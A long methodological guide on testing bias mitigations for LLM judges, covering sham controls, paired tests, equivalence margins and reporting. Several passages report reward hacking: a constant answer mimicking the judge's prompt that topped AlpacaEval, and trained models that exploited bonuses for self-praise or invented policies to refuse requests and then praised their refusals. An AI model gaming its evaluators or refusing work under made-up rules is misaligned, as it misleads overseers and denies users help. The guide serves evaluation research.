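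Without trusted labels, a changed ranking is not evidence that a mitigation helped or harmed the benchmark. If a wordy model drops below a terse one after a length correction, its earlier lead may have come from padding or from useful detail, and the ranking would change the same way in either case. An unchanged ranking is equally ambiguous, because the bias may never have affected the order or the correction may have done nothing.

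People need to label only the comparisons where the mitigation changed the verdict, or a random sample of them, because verdicts that stayed the same can't change the judge's accuracy. The labelers should not see which verdict is the new one.

### Constant answers that won

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, could reach the top of the leading automatic benchmarks. Its answer imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so the judge misread what it was comparing. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. An answer that only asked the judge for a high score won less than 1% of the time.

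The null model's answer was short, so the length correction raised its win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%. The correction did not fail at its task, because the null model was not winning through length. Even a perfect correction for one feature does not fix the judge's other weaknesses.

Later benchmarks changed the judge and the opponents. Arena-Hard originally used GPT-4 for both. Its second version uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, has newer baseline models and offers style control. These changes didn't stop models from exploiting the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge until it learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them and praise its own refusal. This model scored 89.6% on creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge and style control on, compared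 with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

Newer judges may well give these particular answers low scores. A tester can easily check by submitting constant answers, refusals and answers to the wrong question to the corrected benchmark. All of them should score close to zero.

### Why training finds what fixed pairs miss

Fixed pairs test only the features that someone thought of. Training a model against the judge can find other features that the judge rewards, including ones that are rare in ordinary answers.

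This search can make a rare behavior common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers praise themselves, and the judge gives these answers an extra 0.5 points. A random sample of 100 answers from the starting model would contain about one example. With *β* = 0.1, the extra points multiply the probability of a self-praising answer by *e*⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. If self-praise is otherwise unrelated to the reward, its share rises from 1% to 60%.

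Selecting the best of many answers works in a similar but weaker way. A feature found in 2% of answers will appear at least once among 64 candidates for 73% of questions. Srivastava and colleagues were therefore sensible to test Crome by having it pick from increasingly large sets of answers. It kept its advantage over other reward models as the sets grew.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how soon a model began to exploit known biases in its reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the bonus for words after 116 training steps, for a particular format after 301 and for self-praise after 478. It exploited features sooner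 if they tended to appear in good answers early in training. In two of the eight settings it never exploited the bonus, so a short training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The choice of final test also affected which model looked better. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. On Arena-Hard it scored higher with the bonus, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so a team that looked only at Arena-Hard would have preferred the damaged model.

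### Training with a corrected reward

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found preferences for length, flattery and overconfidence in five strong reward models. If only one of these preferences is removed, a model can still exploit the others during training.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B using a reward model and a length penalty, with four runs at each penalty strength. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short factual questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the test also asked them to state their confidence.

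| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

*From Reward Bias Substitution.*

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Training without the penalty caused no such fall, so the penalty was responsible. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed this damage.

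The paper's explanation is that hedging takes words, so penalising length pushed the model towards sounding confident. This is plausible, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, with only four from higher confidence and the other 15 from lower accuracy. The paper also has no test of whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these answers. Asking the original model for equally short answers would show how much brevity alone lowers accuracy.

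A length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the training experiment found no clear increase in flattery.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that a test on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such damage in general, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward is the sum of length, a second spurious feature and real quality. Removing the length term changes the trained model's average quality by −*C*/*β*, where *C* is the covariance of length and quality in the starting model's answers. Quality therefore rises if that model's longer answers tend to be worse and falls if they tend to be better. The test set looks identical in both cases because its answers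 came from a different source. A tester can reduce this problem by drawing the test answers from the model that will be trained, but training may still lead the model to give answers that it rarely gave before.

The source of the data also matters when a reward model only selects answers. In the paper, Llama-3.2-1B wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. The paper compared the fitted length curve with Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations.

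| Measure, averaged over five reward models | No correction | Fitted curve | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score and length, all answers pooled (AlpacaEval) | 0.316 | 0.037 | – |
| The same within each question (AlpacaEval) | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| The same within each question (GSM8K mathematics) | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the selected answers (GSM8K) | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

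*Correlations are average sizes, ignoring direction. From Reward Bias Substitution; the 0.035 is calculated from its figures.*

The fitted curve almost eliminated the pooled correlation but slightly increased the correlation within questions. Only the correlation within questions affects selection, because a reward model chooses among answers to the same question. The pooled figure also includes differences between questions, such as some topics attracting both longer answers and higher scores. The averages make the effects on accuracy look more consistent than they are. Most of the loss came from one reward model, whose accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and nearly all of the gain came from another, whose accuracy rose by the same amount.

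Shinoda and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on preferences labelled by the corrected reward models, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval. With GRM as the reward model, the fixed penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. They suspect the penalty was too strong. It may have been, but the ordinary win rate also reflects the judge's preference for longer answers, so it should fall when answers get shorter. People would have to compare the two models' answers to settle the question.

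Over-correction is easier to see in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which used a corrected score directly as the reward in four runs, each subtracting a larger share of the estimated length bias than the last. Answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. The full correction replaced a push towards short answers with an equally strong push towards long ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked and then fell in every run, including the one where length hardly changed, so length can't have been the only problem.

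### Who should score the trained model

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of it at each training step. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. On science questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric, then averaged 50.4 late in training. With half of the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4 late in training. Dropout slowed the decline, but stopping training at the peak would have helped more, even with the full rubric. Regular scoring by a held-out judge makes it possible to stop there.

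Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the held-out judge can't produce such a decline, since it would shift every score by the same amount. That is true if the judge is equally strict with every answer, but not if it favors or penalizes a feature that changes during training. If Claude gave longer answers lower scores and the model's answers kept getting longer, their scores would fall even if their quality didn't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors might change with the model. Human labels at a few points in training would test for this.

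A judge's agreement with trusted labels on fixed answers is a poor guide to how it will behave when other models are trained against it. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger model they used as the gold standard. A judge that used rubrics but no reasoning reached an agreement of 0.90, and one that reasoned reached 0.89. Models trained against the first judge scored well only with that judge. Models trained against the second also scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found the invented policies.

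The small judge learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, so the two were not independent. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was fooled too. A panel of judges offers some protection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. This rule lowers scores even for honest answers. If each judge independently recognised 90% of the criteria that an answer met, the panel would credit only 73%. Changes in the panel's score during training are therefore more informative than the gap between its score and a single judge's.

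The tester should also read some of the highest-scoring answers. The refusals appeared throughout the 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand, so reading ten would have been enough to notice them.

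## Analysing the results and reaching a verdict

A test produces verdicts from the unmodified judge, the judge with the sham mitigation and the judge with the real mitigation. Before comparing them, the tester has to decide what counts as one observation, because this determines how certain any result can be.

### Choosing the unit

The usual formulas for a margin of error assume independent observations. If a judge evaluates six paraphrases of each pair in both orders, it gives 12 verdicts per question. These verdicts are not independent, because a judge that favours citations in one paraphrase will probably favour them in the other five. The simplest remedy is to average all the verdicts on a question and treat the average as one observation.

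Repeats still help, but less than the same number of independent verdicts would. If each question has *m* verdicts with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1) times what independent verdicts would give. With six verdicts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the margin of error about 1.6 times as wide. *GYROval* (2026) attributes this "design effect" to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and warns that the standard corrections become unreliable below about 50 independent groups.

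*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on three benchmarks with related questions and found that the correct standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the naive ones. The largest ratio came from a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An interval labelled 95% would then contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time.

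Xu and colleagues' results show how certain a gain can look when the unit of analysis is wrong. Each of their pools of 30 texts produced up to 870 verdicts, or up to 4,350 across five pools. For the judge DeepSeek-chat, their length correction raised the share of the best texts found across those five pools from 0.80 to 1.00. Resampling the pools gives an interval of +0.04 to +0.40 for the increase, which seems to establish a gain.

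But all the verdicts in a pool concern the same 30 texts, so there are only five observations. An exact test calculates how often chance would produce a result this extreme if each pool's change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. It gives a p-value of 0.25, which is what three improved pools and two unchanged ones would produce. With *n* pools, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.25 for three pools, 0.06 for five and 0.002 for ten, so no result from five pools could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

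Xu and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which comparisons to run, using ten pools with six random starts in each. They estimate that treating the 60 runs as independent samples would have exaggerated the significance about tenfold, because the six starts in each pool reuse the same stored verdicts.

The right unit of analysis depends on whether the claim is about new questions, which requires testing many questions, or about judges in general, which requires testing many judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 models but groups them by company, because they come from only eight companies and one company made seven of them. Xu and colleagues average the gain for each of their five biased judges and find a mean of +0.24 (p = 0.0005). The judges come from five companies, but all were tested on the same pools of texts. The result is therefore good evidence that the correction works across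 judges on those texts, but weaker evidence that it works on other texts.

### Comparing the same pairs before and after

The judge should see the same pairs in every condition, so that the tester can look at which verdicts changed. Soumik's results for Claude with the combined mitigation make a good example. The accuracies of 58.0% and 69.5% on 400 MT-Bench comparisons imply these counts:

| | Right with the mitigation | Wrong with the mitigation |
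|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 209 | 23 |
| Wrong without it | 69 | 99 |

McNemar's test uses only the 92 verdicts that changed between right and wrong. If the mitigation had no effect on accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 46 of each. The test statistic is

(|69 − 23| − 1)²/(69 + 23) = 45²/92 = 22.0.

The subtracted 1 corrects for using a smooth distribution to approximate whole-number counts. Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 22.0 or higher about three times in a million. The gain is 11.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±4.6. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would widen the margin to ±6.6.

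The 400 comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from only 80 MT-Bench prompts, with about five comparisons per prompt. If changes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is about 1.4 times as large and the statistic falls to roughly 16. Claude's gain would still be significant, since 16 is well above the 3.84 threshold, but a statistic that was just above 3.84 before this correction would fall below it.

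For counterfactual pairs, the tester counts how many verdicts switched from the version with the feature to the version without it, and how many switched the other way. If the judge can call ties, each pair scores +1, 0 or −1, and the tester compares the average change per question with its standard error.

### Subtracting the effect of the sham

A mitigation should be judged by how much further it lowers the bias score than the sham does. If *B*, *S* and *M* are the bias scores for the unmodified judge, the sham and the real mitigation, this difference is (*B* − *M*) − (*B* − *S*) = *S* − *M*. Because *B* cancels out, the tester can compare the mitigation directly with the sham, pair by pair. *B* is still worth reporting because comparing it with *S* shows how much the sham changed the score.

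Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether giving an old and a new version of a judge the same background facts would bring their scores closer together. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations. But packets of irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17, so the content of the background facts probably contributed nothing. Zhang and Yang write that they would have overclaimed three of their own effects without such controls.

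### Correcting for several tests

A team that tests 20 useless mitigations at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false success if the tests are independent. The Holm correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. The team sorts the 20 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Researchers have to fix both the number of tests and the choice of test before seeing the results, because reasonable analyses can reach different verdicts. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning has the third-smallest p-value in Soumik's MT-Bench results, so that p-value must be below 0.0028 if there are 20 tests and below 0.01 if there are seven. McNemar's test gives 0.004, which is significant only if there are seven tests, while a regression gives 0.0009, which is significant in both cases. The paper mentions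 both numbers of tests, and reports in some places that two gains remain significant after correction and in others that three do.

A tester who checks a mitigation on several topics and wants to claim that it works in one of them, such as mathematics, has to correct for testing the others. The tester doesn't need this correction when claiming removal only if every topic passes, because extra topics make that claim harder to establish. However, requiring every topic to pass makes the test more likely to miss a real success. If each of four topics independently has an 80% chance of passing, all four will pass only 41% of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 1.5 times as many pairs in each topic.

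### Why finding no bias isn't evidence of removal

With 50 pairs and no ties, the margin of error is about ±0.28, so a judge with a true score of +0.20 would show no significant bias in roughly seven tests out of ten. A team that ran such a small test could therefore appear to have removed a moderate bias that is still there.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the same mistake in psychology. In one journal, 108 articles contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim only on a non-significant result.

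GPT-4o's results with Soumik's combined mitigation are a similar case. The net gain of three verdicts is 0.75 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.2. Soumik rightly warns against reading this as no effect, but puts the smallest detectable gain at 4 to 5 points, which assumes that 40 to 50 verdicts change. For GPT-4o, 81 changed, so the true gain would have to be about 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

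An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any remaining bias is negligible. The tester first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest remaining bias they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the data rule out a bias above the margin and a bias below minus the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits. A mitigation can pass only if the test was precise enough to detect a bias that matters.

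*Inside the Unfair Judge* uses this method to check that its altered answers were as good as the originals. Annotators rated 250 pairs for each of two biases on a 5-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. No average differed significantly from 3, but the paper treats this as insufficient and also shows that every average was within 0.30 of 3, a margin fixed beforehand.

### How many pairs it takes

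For a signed bias score with no ties and no true bias, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)²/margin².

The 1.645 comes from the two 5% tests. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing, with the 20% chance of failure split between the two sides. A margin of ±0.05 requires about 3,400 pairs.

| Margin | Pairs, no ties | Pairs, half of them ties | Verdicts, six per question |
|---|---|---|---|
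| ±0.05 | 3,400 | 1,700 | 8,600 on 1,400 questions |
| ±0.10 | 860 | 430 | 2,100 on 360 questions |
| ±0.20 | 210 | 110 | 540 on 90 questions |

*Calculated for a true bias of zero. The last column assumes no ties and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same question.*

Ties lower the number because a tied pair adds nothing to the spread of the scores. They also make the bias test easier to pass, even for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones, so the bias result counts only if the judge also passes its test on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

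Collecting six verdicts per question requires more than twice as many verdicts in total but fewer than half as many questions. This is worthwhile when writing a question takes much more work than collecting a verdict.

A small remaining bias sharply increases the number of pairs needed. If the true score is +0.025 and the margin is ±0.05, the test needs about 9,900 pairs for the same 80% chance of passing. A tester who expects some bias to remain should plan for a larger sample instead of relying on the table.

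The quality tests need only be one-sided because a mitigation that makes the judge more accurate does no harm. The tester only has to rule out a loss larger than a fixed allowance. *AltRA-Test* (2026) also distinguishes one-sided from two-sided tests when testing whether a model can replace a human annotator. Its standard version passes a model that raises agreement among the annotators, while its equivalence version fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin. The bias tests should be two-sided because over-correction is also a failure.

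### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect the smallest difference that would matter to someone using the results. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain start to say they feel slightly better when their score on a 100-millimetre pain scale improves by about 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller differences as negligible.

For a leaderboard, the equivalent is the gap between ranked models. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always uses headings and the other never does. A bias score of *b* moves the first model's win rate from 50% to 50% + *b*/2. If the smallest lead that counts as real is 55% to 45%, a bias of 0.10 could create or cancel it. A margin of ±0.05 limits the distortion to 2.5 points, half the distance from 50% to 55%. If the models differ in their use of headings on only half of the questions, a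 margin of ±0.10 gives the same limit.

This calculation is deliberately cautious, because a preference changes fewer verdicts when one answer is clearly better. The margin may still need to be stricter when the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward.

The benchmark must also be able to detect the gap. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from zero, mainly because the benchmark had too few prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports overlapping intervals for all neighbouring models on another leaderboard after allowing for variation between prompts. Gaps like these do not justify a very small margin.

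Two other ways of setting the margin are riskier. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses a fraction of the variation among human annotators. This makes sense when the judge is meant to match human taste, but careless annotators vary more, which widens the margin and makes the test easier to pass. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their sample can detect. In a mitigation test, this would give smaller samples wider margins.

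A tester who didn't fix an equivalence margin in advance can still report which effect sizes the data exclude. For several null results, Zhang and Yang report the smallest margin at which each result would have passed an equivalence test. They explicitly don't call these results equivalence, because they derived the margins from the data.

### One mitigation carried through every check

Suppose a team adds a warning to a judge's prompt to ignore bracketed citations. The benchmark measures accuracy, and under its written statement, citations don't count. The team fixes a margin of ±0.10 and allows accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. It uses 2,000 counterfactual pairs, each from a different question, half on general knowledge and half on technical subjects. The judge can't call ties, and the sham is an equally long paragraph about spelling.

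| Check | Sham → warning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score (+0.40 for the unmodified judge) | +0.35 → +0.05 | The warning lowers bias by 0.30 more than the sham (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34) |
| Repeated runs | Same verdict 95% → 94% of the time | Little sign of extra noise |
| Identical answers | First answer picked 51% → 51% of the time | No new preference |
| 1,000 clear-quality pairs | 91% → 90% right | The loss is at most 2.4 points, within the allowance |
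| Those where the better answer has the citation | 95% → 91% right | See the next row |
| Those where the worse answer has it | 87% → 89% right | The gap shrinks but doesn't reverse, so no sign of over-correction |
| Remaining bias, all topics | 90% interval +0.01 to +0.09 | Inside the margin |
| Remaining bias, general knowledge | 90% interval −0.04 to +0.06 | Inside the margin |
| Remaining bias, technical subjects | 90% interval +0.04 to +0.14 | Could be outside the margin |
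| "As any standard textbook confirms" | +0.30 → +0.27 | The preference for authority mostly remains |
| Length bias | +0.10 → +0.11 | No sign of a shift to length |
| Two judges from other companies | Bias falls by 0.25 and 0.02 | The warning doesn't work on every judge |
| Human labels on 300 changed verdicts | People side with the new verdict in 180 | The changes improve the benchmark |

*An invented example. The intervals on remaining bias apply to the judge with the warning.*

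The fall of 0.30 comes from 400 pairs in which the judge switched to the plain version and 100 in which it switched to the cited one. On the clear-quality pairs, 40 verdicts became wrong and 30 became right. McNemar's test on the human labels gives 59²/300 = 11.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The average bias passes the equivalence test, but the bias on technical subjects doesn't. A team that checked only the average would miss this and report that it had removed the preference. Testing more pairs is unlikely to help, because if the true score on technical subjects is +0.09, it would take about 60,000 pairs to show that it lies inside the margin. The money would be better spent on improving the warning.

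The tester can then apply this rule:

| Verdict | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Removed within the margin | The bias falls relative to the sham, accuracy passes, and no other bias clearly rises. The 90% interval on the remaining bias lies inside the margin in every planned topic and for every held-out wording. |
| Reduced | The bias falls relative to the sham, accuracy passes, and no other bias clearly rises, but at least one 90% interval extends outside the margin. |
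| Only shifted | The bias falls relative to the sham and accuracy passes, but another cue, topic or bias clearly moves further from its target. |
| Undetermined | The data don't establish a fall relative to the sham, or accuracy fails its test. |

*"Clearly" means that the 95% interval on the change excludes zero after correction for multiple tests.*

The verdict on the warning is "reduced", and it applies only to bracketed citations with this judge. If the score for the textbook phrase had risen from +0.30 to +0.45, the verdict would have been "only shifted". With 30 pairs and the same rates, the interval on the fall would have run from −0.04 to +0.64, which includes zero, so the verdict would have been "undetermined".

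If a mitigation fails the accuracy test, the verdict is "undetermined" because noise could explain the lower bias score, but the team should still report the damage to accuracy as a finding. The team should also report that a mitigation has no meaningful effect if the whole interval for the change relative to the sham lies inside the margin.

### What to publish

Readers can check a verdict only if they can repeat the analysis with a different unit, a different treatment of ties or a different margin. A report should therefore include:

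- the written statement of what the benchmark measures, with the margin, topics, unit and main tests, all dated before the final run,
- the full prompts for the judge, the mitigation and the sham,
- every test pair, with the number of pairs dropped and the reasons,
- every raw verdict, with its question, answer order, run and condition,
- the number of independent questions or pools as well as the number of verdicts,
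- the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the number of ties,
- results for every topic and every test, including those that failed,
- the trusted labels, who made them and how often they agreed.

Zhang and Yang come close to this standard. They locked their prompts and analysis code before each stage, logged 17 later amendments, and released all 14,882 judge calls and a list of every test with its outcome. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs per judge and results from more than one judge. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons, repeated questions and multiple tests, so the analysis needn't take long.

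The exact version of the judge also matters. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models under general names that can later point to newer versions. Anyone who reruns that experiment and gets a different result may not be able to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the judge had changed.
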